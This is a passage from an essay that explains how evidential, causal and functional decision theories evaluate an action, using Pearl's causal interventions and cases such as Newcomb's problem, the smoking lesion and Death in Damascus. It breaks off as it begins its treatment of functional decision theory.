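# Causal and logical interventions: how decision theories vary a model of the world to evaluate an action

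## Why evaluating an action means altering a model of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. According to the main theories, the agent should work out how good the possible results would be if it took each option, weight them by their probabilities, and take the option that comes out best. The theories differ on what it means to say that a result would occur if the agent took an option.

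Causal decision theory grew out of work by philosophers in the 1970s and early 1980s, among them Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory as a rival. Under both theories, an agent evaluates an option by altering a model of the world, but she alters a different part of it. In causal decision theory, she changes her physical action and lets only the action's effects change with it. In functional decision theory, she changes the output of the computation by which she decides, so the outputs of all copies of that computation and all accurate predictions of it change too.

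### The actions an agent does not take

To compare its options, an agent needs to estimate the consequences of each one before it acts. It will take only one of them, so it can never observe what would have followed from the others. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes these estimates as counterfactuals, which are claims about the consequences of actions that never happen.

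In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while he varies what he does. He needs two models of the next few weeks, one in which he studies and probably passes and one in which he doesn't study and probably fails, and at most one of them can turn out to be true.

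An agent can't use elementary logic to work out what would happen if it took an action that it doesn't take. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. In elementary logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. So "if that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" is true, and so is "if that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted". An agent that judged its untaken options this way could prove anything about them.

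Conditional probability cannot evaluate an action that the agent is certain it will not take. An agent could use it to evaluate other actions by treating each one as news and calculating how likely the various outcomes are, given that news. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. Suppose an agent can have either a $5 note or a $10 note and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, and the formula divides by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses this "five-and-ten problem" to show how self-knowledge can break ordinary methods of reasoning about one's own actions. The problem does not depend on any oddity in the agent's psychology because, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) observes, an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives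 probability zero to every action that the agent will not in fact take.

Real agents are rarely that certain, and a small positive probability avoids the division by zero. But a second problem remains, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates with an example. Suppose an agent is almost sure to take a mediocre action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. If it learned that it had taken the best action, it should conclude that its circuits were damaged, and it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action then looks bad because taking it would be evidence of damage, even though the damage is irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

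### The formula and the part in dispute

All the theories discussed so far fit one formula, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Gibbard and Harper. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, a number for how much the agent values it, and x is what the agent has observed. The hooked arrow means "if the agent did this, then", so P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in an imagined situation where the agent does a after observing x. The agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest sum.

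Everyone in this debate accepts the utilities and the multiplying and adding; they disagree about the hooked arrow. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, holds that decision theories differ over the standpoint from which an agent should assess its possible actions, not over what is valuable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, writes the same part of the formula as the probability that an outcome would prevail "had action do(X=x) been performed", and remarks that after decades of debate philosophers still seem baffled about what belongs there.

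Yudkowsky and Soares turn the formula into a procedure an agent could carry out. The agent has a world model that represents its situation, which might be a handful of beliefs, a full probability distribution or an approximation inside a neural network. For each action, the agent makes an altered version of the model in which it takes that action, and uses this version to find the probabilities of the outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the altered version the agent's hypothetical for the action. The agent builds the hypothetical from its beliefs and discards it after use, without ever believing it. An agent can therefore be quite sure that it will decline an offer and still construct a hypothetical in which it accepts.

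On this account, a decision theory has to specify what the world model must contain and how to derive the hypotheticals from it.

### Seeing a sprinkler off and switching it off

The usual tool for making such alterations precise is the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. To find the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values, we multiply the matching entries from each table.

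A standard example, which Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses in a slightly longer form, has four variables: the season, whether the sprinkler is on, whether it rains, and whether the grass is wet. Arrows run from the season to the sprinkler and to the rain, and from both of these to the grass. The whole distribution is then

P(season, sprinkler, rain, grass) = P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(grass | sprinkler, rain)

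where the upright bar means "given". Suppose that a timer usually runs the sprinkler according to the season, that the grass is wet exactly when the sprinkler runs or it rains, and that the remaining numbers are these:

| Season | Probability of the season | Sprinkler on | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rainy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A caretaker who looks after the garden from abroad, and has lost track of the season there, learns that the sprinkler is off. She should update everything in the model on this news, which is called conditioning. The sprinkler is off far more often in the rainy season, so the probability that it is the rainy season rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of rain becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. With the sprinkler off, only rain can wet the grass, so the probability of wet grass is also 0.50.

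Now suppose instead that she switches the sprinkler off herself, by remote control. The sprinkler no longer responds to the season, so its being off carries no information about the season. To represent this she deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, fixes the sprinkler at "off" and leaves every other table alone. Both seasons keep their probability of 0.5, and the probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The grass is wet with probability 0.35. In the notation that Pearl introduced, this is P(grass wet | do(sprinkler = off)), and in general

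P(season, rain, grass | do(sprinkler = off)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(grass | sprinkler = off, rain)

This is the earlier product without the factor that linked the sprinkler to the season. Pearl distinguishes seeing from doing. If the caretaker sees that the sprinkler is off, she can reason back to the season and then to the rain, but if she switches it off herself, she can reason only forward to the grass.

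Conditioning on an action and setting it as a variable can lead to different choices. Suppose wet grass is worth 10 to the caretaker and running the sprinkler costs her 6. With the sprinkler on, the grass is certainly wet, so that option is worth 10 − 6 = 4 under either operation. Leaving it off is worth 0.50 × 10 = 5 if she conditions and 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 if she sets the variable. Conditioning therefore favours leaving the sprinkler off, while setting the variable favours running it. Conditioning gives this result because it counts her choice as evidence of the rainy season, even though her choice cannot affect the season. Pearl lists similar absurdities, such as patients avoiding the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. Defenders of conditioning reply that a caretaker who knows she is overriding the timer should have a model in which her act is no evidence about the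 season, and in that model the two operations agree. The harder cases are those where the correlation remains after the agent has put everything she knows into the model.

The arrows in such a diagram must represent more than statistical information, or setting a variable would make no sense. In Pearl's example, an arrow from smoke to fire, with suitable probability tables, reproduces the observed frequencies as well as an arrow from fire to smoke. But only the arrow from fire to smoke correctly represents the fact that putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not stop the fire. In a causal Bayesian network, all arrows run from cause to effect, and only in such a network does deleting the arrows into a variable correspond to an intervention in the world. According to the artint.info textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a variable in a causal network must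 have the same probabilities whether one observes its parents at certain values or sets them to those values.

### Three theories and two test cases

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility when it conditions its model on taking that option. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the option with the highest expected utility when a causal intervention sets its physical action, cutting the action off from its causes and changing only its effects. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it chooses an output of its decision function, the rule that turns its beliefs and aims into an action. It chooses the output with the highest expected utility when a logical intervention sets that output and changes everything that depends on it.

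*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) likewise treats EDT, CDT and timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, as using the same expected-utility calculation but changing the network in different ways beforehand. These differences don't affect most everyday decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same action whenever everything correlated with the agent's action is an effect of that action. The theories can disagree only when something else, typically another agent's prediction or decision, is correlated with the action but not caused by it.

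The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice, and she put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The contents can no longer change when the agent chooses.

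*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is an ordinary part of the physical world and does not see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, plays only once and cares only about the money. The predictor must also be accurate separately among people who take one box and among people who take two. An overall success rate would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 took both boxes, somebody who always guessed "both" would be right 99% of the time without any skill.

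Whether such a predictor could exist is disputed. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, considers the situation science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks that present-day methods could yield a predictor accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different actions, but that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. He also notes that people have argued for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus on what the agent should do.

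In the twin prisoner's dilemma the predictor gives way to a second agent. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem cell for cell:

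| | Predictor expected one box, or twin cooperates | Predictor expected two boxes, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the closed box, or cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes, or defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, pointed out that in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, each twin faces a Newcomb problem. In both problems, the agent can't causally affect which column of the payoff table she is in, but the column is strongly correlated with the row she picks. The dollar amounts represent utilities directly, as in Yudkowsky and Soares, so a second thousand dollars is worth as much as the first.

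### From the model to a choice

Evaluating the options in either case takes six steps, and the theories can part ways at nearly every one.

1. Build the model. The agent needs variables and their probabilities. Under CDT it also needs a graph of causes, and under FDT a graph that includes the outputs of computations and whatever depends on them.

2. Choose the option variable, the one whose value the agent treats as being up to it. *Decision theory* names three candidates: the action, the physical circuitry that produces the action, and the output of the algorithm which that circuitry runs. In *Operationalizing FDT*, for instance, the agent sets a node labelled "Does my algorithm pay?", where a causal decision theorist would set the act of paying. An agent that picks an output must also settle which other systems run the same algorithm.

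3. Set the variable to the value under consideration, once for each option. This is the point at which an evidential decision theorist conditions and the other two intervene.

4. Spread the change. The agent recomputes every variable downstream of the one it has set, meaning everything that depends on it directly or through other variables, and leaves the rest as they were. In a causal graph this is routine. For logical dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out what the graph should look like.

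5. Deal with observations. An agent has usually seen something before it acts, and what it saw may itself depend on the variable it is setting. artint.info reads P(x | do(z), y) as the probability of x after one does z and then observes y. The reverse order calls for more care, because doing z could make an earlier observation no longer true. In the two cases above the agent sees neither the prediction nor the twin's choice beforehand, so this step gives no trouble there.

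6. Compare. The agent works out the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the option with the highest.

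## Setting the action and holding its causes fixed

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the option variable is the agent's physical act, and the agent sets it the way the caretaker sets her sprinkler by remote control. The rule for doing this in any causal network can be stated in one line. Most of the argument about CDT is over whether a choice is enough like an intervention from outside the network for the rule to apply.

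### Removing one factor from the product

The caretaker's calculation, which dropped the sprinkler's own factor from the product of probabilities, works for any variable X in a causal network with variables V₁ to Vₙ. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define the do-operator in this way:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over every variable except X

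This holds for sets of values in which X equals x. All other sets of values get probability zero.

Pearl writes the rule in a second form, which is easier to compare with conditioning. Let Y stand for the variables that X can affect and Z for all the rest. Then

P(y, z | x) = P(x, y, z) / P(x)

P(y, z | do(x)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

When the agent conditions on an action, she divides the joint probability of each past and the action by the action's overall probability, so a past that made the action likely gains probability relative to one that made it unlikely. When she intervenes, she divides each joint probability by the probability of the action given that past, so every past keeps its original probability. In the garden, "dry season and sprinkler off" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and "rainy season and sprinkler off" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing both by 0.5, the overall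 probability that the sprinkler is off, gives 0.2 for the dry season and 0.8 for the rainy season, which is what the caretaker believes after seeing the sprinkler off. Dividing the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8 gives 0.5 for each season, the probabilities she started with.

The product form also works for an action that the agent is certain she won't take, because the calculation no longer includes the action's probability. An agent who is certain she will take the $10 note can still evaluate taking the $5 note, provided her model has an entry for what follows from taking it.

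With this operation in hand, Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT as

CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of causes, x is what she has observed, and E(V) is the expected value of V, the utility of the outcome.

### Two boxes and defection

In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box, and the box and the act together determine how much money she gets. The only arrow out of the act goes to the money. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the predisposition, so the probability that the box is full is the same number p in both of her hypotheticals. Her two options are then worth

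One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs, so the calculation is the same, with p now the probability that the twin cooperates.

| p | One box, or cooperate | Both boxes, or defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
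| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who conditions on her action uses a different row of this table for each action. She evaluates one-boxing with p = 0.99 and two-boxing with p = 0.01, so she compares $990,000 with $11,000.

A causal agent who understands herself should expect to be on the top row, because she can see that she will take both boxes and that a competent predictor will have predicted this. She usually leaves with $1,000. She still thinks she chose correctly, since she believes she would have left with nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

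A causal agent's verdict depends on when she acts. Yudkowsky and Soares recall a thought experiment in which, before the predictor has studied her, someone offers her a binding contract to take one box. Signing affects the prediction, so a causal intervention on signing raises p to 0.99, and she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract. Once the predictor has left, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of it.

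### Why the causes stay fixed

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, illustrates the appeal of the causal rule with a football coach, Pete Carroll, whose team lost the Super Bowl after he called a pass on its last offensive play. Carroll wants to know what a run would have led to in the situation he was in, because he may face a similar one again. To find out, he has to keep the situation as it was and vary only the call. Learning what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run wouldn't help him coach.

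The standard case for holding causes fixed is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion both makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

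Suppose that in her model people smoke exactly when they have the lesion. If she conditions on refraining, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.99, and refraining is worth $990,000. If she conditions on smoking, the chance is 0.01, and smoking is worth $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If she decides by conditioning, she therefore gives up a harmless pleasure because refraining is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. If she intervenes instead, she cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Her chance of escaping cancer is the same under both options, so smoking is worth $1,000 more.

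These are the figures from Newcomb's problem with new labels. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the parallel to argue that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke. FDT agents do both, reasoning that a predictor responds to how they decide and a lesion doesn't. Even a causal agent treats the two cases differently if she can commit early. She would gladly sign a contract to take one box, but a contract not to smoke would cost her $1,000 without changing the state of her arteries.

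Evidential decision theorists have a good reply to the lesion case. According to the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and the agent can notice whether she has the craving. Once she has taken it into account, her decision to smoke tells her nothing more about the lesion. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the general strategy, using a gene in place of the lesion. A sophisticated evidential agent conditions on whatever confounds the correlation, and among people with the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often:

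P(cancer | gene, smoking) = P(cancer | gene, no smoking)

Yudkowsky and Soares concede even more and call the problem "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the agent would have no correlation to worry about. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

So the lesion is weak evidence against EDT. It does show that the causal rule is convenient, since it gives the sensible verdict without requiring the agent to notice a craving first. But she must know the causal graph. Vassend argues that evidential agents need much the same knowledge, because picking out the confounders amounts to causal reasoning. He also argues that the strategy of picking them out has limits. Sometimes the best act is clearly one that has no influence on the outcome the agent wants, and he claims that such an act can never come out best in EDT.

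### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

The founders of CDT did not use graphs. Gibbard and Harper, in 1978, wrote the theory with counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if I did A, O would happen":

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O), summed over the outcomes O

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if ... then", and V(O) is how much the agent values O. In Newcomb's problem the agent holds the contents of the closed box fixed across both actions, so she gives the same probability p to "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and to "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000".

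David Lewis, in 1981, moved the uncertainty to a different place. He defined a dependency hypothesis as a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK), summed over the dependency hypotheses K

where V(AK) is the value of doing A when K is true. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses. In one the closed box holds the million whatever the agent does, and in the other it is empty whatever she does. The causal character of the formula lies in the weight P(K). An evidential agent would use P(K | A) and let her act count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Lewis's agent uses the same weights for every act, which does the work of cutting the arrow into the act.

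Philosophers dispute whether these are all the same theory. Brian Hedden has argued that counterfactual decision theory differs from CDT and is better. Dmitri Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that all of CDT's founders accepted counterfactual versions of it and disagreed mainly about how much is counterfactually determinate. Gibbard and Harper assumed that every option has a definite outcome that would result from it. Gallow shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Somebody offers you a $1 bet on a coin toss at a price of $100. If no fact settles how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, and the formula permits you to take it.

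Lewis and Skyrms assumed only that each outcome would have a definite chance if the agent took the option, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed even the chances to be indeterminate and used a procedure called imaging. To image on an act, the agent moves the probability of each possible world in which she doesn't do it to the most similar worlds in which she does. Gallow proves that these formulas agree when the relevant facts are determinate.

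Imaging also connects the philosophers' versions to the graphs. Pearl proves that it gives the same probabilities as the do-operator if worlds with the same past count as equally similar, and if equally similar worlds divide the probability they receive in proportion to their prior probabilities. The two methods differ in how they handle vague options. If a traveller tells a taxi driver to go to either of two restaurants, imaging gives a probability for each, while the do-operator gives no answer until someone specifies how the driver will choose. For options as definite as "take one box", the choice between counterfactuals, dependency hypotheses and graphs makes little practical difference, and an objection to one usually applies to the others.

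### Whether a choice is an intervention

The caretaker's remote control operates the sprinkler from outside the garden, but an agent's choice isn't set from outside in this way. Her temperament, her habits and the arguments she has read all help to cause it, and in Newcomb's problem some of those causes also influence the predictor.

Vassend traces the graph-based version of CDT to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, with later work by Christopher Hitchcock (2016) and Stern. In this version, an intervention is a variable added as an extra cause of the act. Stern, following Meek and Glymour, requires that this variable be able to fix the act at any value, have a neutral setting that leaves the act to its usual causes, and not vary with those causes. An agent who conditions on such a variable learns nothing about her predisposition, so conditioning on "an intervention makes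 me take both boxes" gives CDT's answer, while conditioning on "I take both boxes" gives EDT's.

Whether an agent's choice meets the definition is therefore a factual question, and in Newcomb's problem it apparently doesn't. If her choice were independent of everything the predictor had studied, the predictor could not be right 99% of the time. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give an everyday example of the same difficulty. Suppose you give someone a large sum of money and tell her it is stolen. You have made her wealthy, but whether you have intervened on her wealth alone depends on whether knowing about the theft also affects her happiness directly. You need causal knowledge to tell whether an action is an intervention. In their framework, decisions need not be interventions of this pure kind.

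MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way to measure the quantity that a causal agent calculates. An experimenter would find people enough like the agent who face the same problem, assign each of them an action at random, and record what they get. The experimenter must be an outsider whom no predictor foresaw. If the predictor expected half the participants to take one box and filled the boxes accordingly, and the experimenter then tossed a coin for each participant, half the boxes in each group would be full on average. The one-boxers would average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000, which is the same $1,000 difference that CDT calculates. If the predictor had foreseen the coin tosses with 99% accuracy, the averages would have been $990,000 and $11,000.

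I don't think a causal decision theorist should find this reading embarrassing, but it does narrow her claim.

The trial measures what happens when somebody unexpectedly overrides a person's choice, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem is making the choice that the predictor tried to predict. To defend two-boxing, causal decision theorists have to hold that the effect of an override is still the right guide for someone who isn't overriding anything. They usually argue that a deliberating agent must treat her choice as up to her and the contents of the box as outside her control.

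Interventionists have mostly kept to that position. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, the theories of Hitchcock and Stern differ from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future events it is about, such as a working crystal ball would provide.

### Changing the act without the process behind it

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this point into an objection. Suppose the predictor is perfect and a causal agent has just left with $1,000. If she is asked what would have happened had she taken one box, she answers that she would have left with nothing. In her hypothetical, a predictor she knows to be perfect makes a mistake about exactly the decision she is facing. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

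Their most damaging example is a version of the Death in Damascus problem. Death perfectly predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and will collect her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. Let s be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. For a causal agent, staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If she expects to stay, s is close to 1 and fleeing looks better, but once she expects to flee, s is close to 0 and staying looks better.

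Joyce has proposed that such an agent should adjust her beliefs until she is indifferent. Here that happens at s = 0.5005, where each city is worth $499,500. Suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Using it would give her a real 50% chance of survival. But she values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the same as each city, so she won't pay the dollar, even though she knows that she will die without the coin.

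The causal decision theorist's best general answer is that every account of untaken actions has to break something. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out the problem for a world with deterministic laws, where the initial conditions and the laws together fix everything that happens. Four claims about an agent who might have chosen otherwise all look true:

1. If she had chosen otherwise, no law of nature would have been broken.
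2. If she had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had chosen otherwise, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true had she chosen otherwise, then whatever follows from them would have been true as well.

They can't all be true. The same laws and the same initial conditions entail the same history, including the choice she actually made.

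Lewis gave up the first claim. According to Stern, Lewis ranks worlds as more similar to ours first by whether they lack large, widespread violations of law, then by how large a region of actual history they match, and only then by whether they lack small, local violations. The nearest world in which the agent takes one box is therefore just like ours until shortly before she chooses, when a tiny miracle in her brain changes her choice. By then the predictor has already studied her and filled the boxes, so their contents stay the same. Pearl likens his surgery on the graph to Lewis's "little miracle".

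This answers part of the objection. Using an impossible hypothetical can't be a fault in itself, since FDT agents also use one when they suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. But the reply doesn't show that the break belongs between the agent's decision process and her act. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the causal agent discards the wrong correlations, and Lewis designed his standards to discard those correlations.

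### Bets on a miracle and on the past

The miracles also bring trouble of their own. Gallow adapts two bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the first, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them, and she must take one of these:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better for someone who is certain there are no miracles, but CDT recommends B if she reasons with Lewis's counterfactuals. If she is going to take A, it would pay $10, while taking B would require a miracle and pay $11. If she is going to take B, it would pay $1, while taking A would require a miracle and pay nothing. B would therefore pay $1 more in either case.

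Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, instead give up the second claim and hold that the distant past would have been slightly different. This avoids the problem in the first bet, but not in a variant that replaces "no miracle" with "the initial conditions were as they actually were" and keeps the same payoffs. In that variant, the same reasoning again leads to bet B.

*Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* describes a related difficulty that doesn't involve a bet. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity. Under Lewis's standards, it is likely that if he gave the money, he would turn out to have devoted his life to a mistake. By Gibbard and Harper's formula, he should therefore keep it. Sobel proposes counting a result against an act only if the act would cause it or if it is the case anyway.

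Causal decision theorists have answered Ahmed in several ways. Joyce denies that the agent faces a genuine decision in such cases, and Dorr suspects that our judgements about such outlandish situations are unreliable. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson propose a modified theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks it deals with Ahmed's cases but doubts that it still recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Recommending two boxes was the original reason for having a causal theory.

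Gallow keeps the first three claims and rejects the fourth. He evaluates counterfactuals with small causal models. Let B be 1 if the agent bets on a miracle, M be 1 if there is a miracle, and W be 1 if she wins. The model has one equation, W = B × M. In fact M is 0. Setting B to 1 leaves M at 0, so W is 0 and she would have lost. A second model, which replaces M with a variable C for the initial conditions, shows in the same way that she would have lost a bet on a different past. The two models can't be combined, because Gallow admits only variables whose values can occur in every combination, and "no miracle" together with "same initial conditions" entails that she doesn't bet. So the laws would have held, and the past would have been the same, but it doesn't follow that both would have been true together.

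The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections to Gallow's account. One is that two correct partial models of the world's causal structure should fit into a larger correct one. Another is that, on Gallow's account, the agent should accept a bet that there is no miracle and a bet that the initial conditions are the actual ones, but the account does not determine whether the agent should accept a single bet whose payoff depends on both.

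A third objection seems more serious. Suppose the laws have a general form with one adjustable number. Given the actual number, a certain event happens and the agent declines a bet that it never happened, but the same initial conditions with a different number lead to a history in which the event didn't happen and she takes the bet. If the model has a variable for the general form of the laws, rather than for the exact laws, every combination of its variables' values is possible. Setting her act to "bet" then yields the result that she would have won, as though betting could change the past. Gallow's account gives the right verdict on Ahmed's bets, but it seems to do so only if the variables are chosen carefully.

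### Dominance under each theory

The most familiar argument for two-boxing doesn't use this machinery. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so two-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument restates CDT and gives it no independent support. Checking for dominance means changing the act while holding something else constant, and decision theories differ on what to hold constant. If the agent holds the prediction's accuracy constant, switching from one box to two makes her poorer. If she compares options by conditioning, refraining from smoking "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem.

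Dominance reasoning needs a prior view of what depends on what. The student who reasoned that he would pass or fail whether or not he studied went wrong because he ignored that passing depends on studying. Causal decision theorists can still argue that their view is the natural one when the box's contents are already settled. A friend who could see inside the box and wished the agent well would want her to take both boxes, whether the friend saw a million dollars or nothing. A functional decision theorist will answer that the friend, too, is holding the prediction fixed while she imagines the act changing. The example makes the causal view more vivid, but I doubt it would persuade anyone who has rejected that view.

 

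### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much their followers earn. Newcomb's problem doesn't settle the dispute by that standard, because a two-boxer can say that the one-boxers were already rich before they chose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give a case where that excuse is harder to make.

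A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice, with 75% accuracy, and has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. If she predicted the buyer would buy neither, both boxes contain $3.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of the first and the second box. The boxes then hold $3 with probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one of them is no more than one half, and the corresponding box has an expected content of $1.50 or more. A causal agent holds the contents fixed, so she expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying that box at its $1 price, and she buys it. But the seller is right three times in four, so the box she buys holds $3 only a quarter of the time. It contains $0.75 on average, which gives her an average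 loss of $0.25.

Joyce's method of deliberating until one's beliefs settle doesn't help her, because the argument works for any values of p₁ and p₂. Tossing a truly random coin to pick a box would help, because the seller could then be right only half the time, and she would gain $0.50 on average. The case therefore requires that buyers can't randomise in a way the seller fails to predict.

A causal decision theorist can also reply that someone who predictably declines to buy is passing up a $2 profit, since each box probably contains $3 and sells for $1. On this view, the seller rewards people for not buying, as Newcomb's predictor rewards people for leaving $1,000 behind. But the one-boxer's million depends on what the predictor put in the box, whereas someone who declines the seller's offer keeps what she had however the seller filled the boxes, so the buyer can't blame her loss on having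 had worse opportunities.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to two stages. In Schwarz's description in *More troublesome sequential choices*, the agent can first pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. If she doesn't pay, she faces the two boxes as before. At the first stage, she predicts her later purchase rather than setting it, so the purchase is still correlated with the seller's prediction in her model. She foresees that she will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. This is a certain loss, which she could have avoided by refusing both the fee and the boxes.

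Choosing a whole plan at the start makes things worse for a causal agent if the seller has already filled the boxes. She holds their contents fixed across all the plans she compares, so she plans to skip the fee and buy a box, which loses $0.25 on average. She would plan to refuse both only if she could commit herself before the seller made the prediction.

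## Setting the output of a computation wherever it is run

An agent can apply the causal decision theorist's method of intervention to something other than her act. In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon compares agents who each set one of three variables: the action, the physical make-up that produces the action, or the output of the algorithm that the make-up runs. They intervene in the same way but choose differently, because different things depend on each variable.

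### The act, the brain and the algorithm

These agents don't all make the same choice in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor scans the agent's brain before filling the box. An agent who sets her action holds the scan result fixed and takes both boxes. An agent who sets her make-up takes one box, because she reasons that a brain disposed to one-boxing would have led the predictor to put the million in the box. An agent who sets the output of her algorithm also takes one box, because the predictor uses the scan to work out that output.

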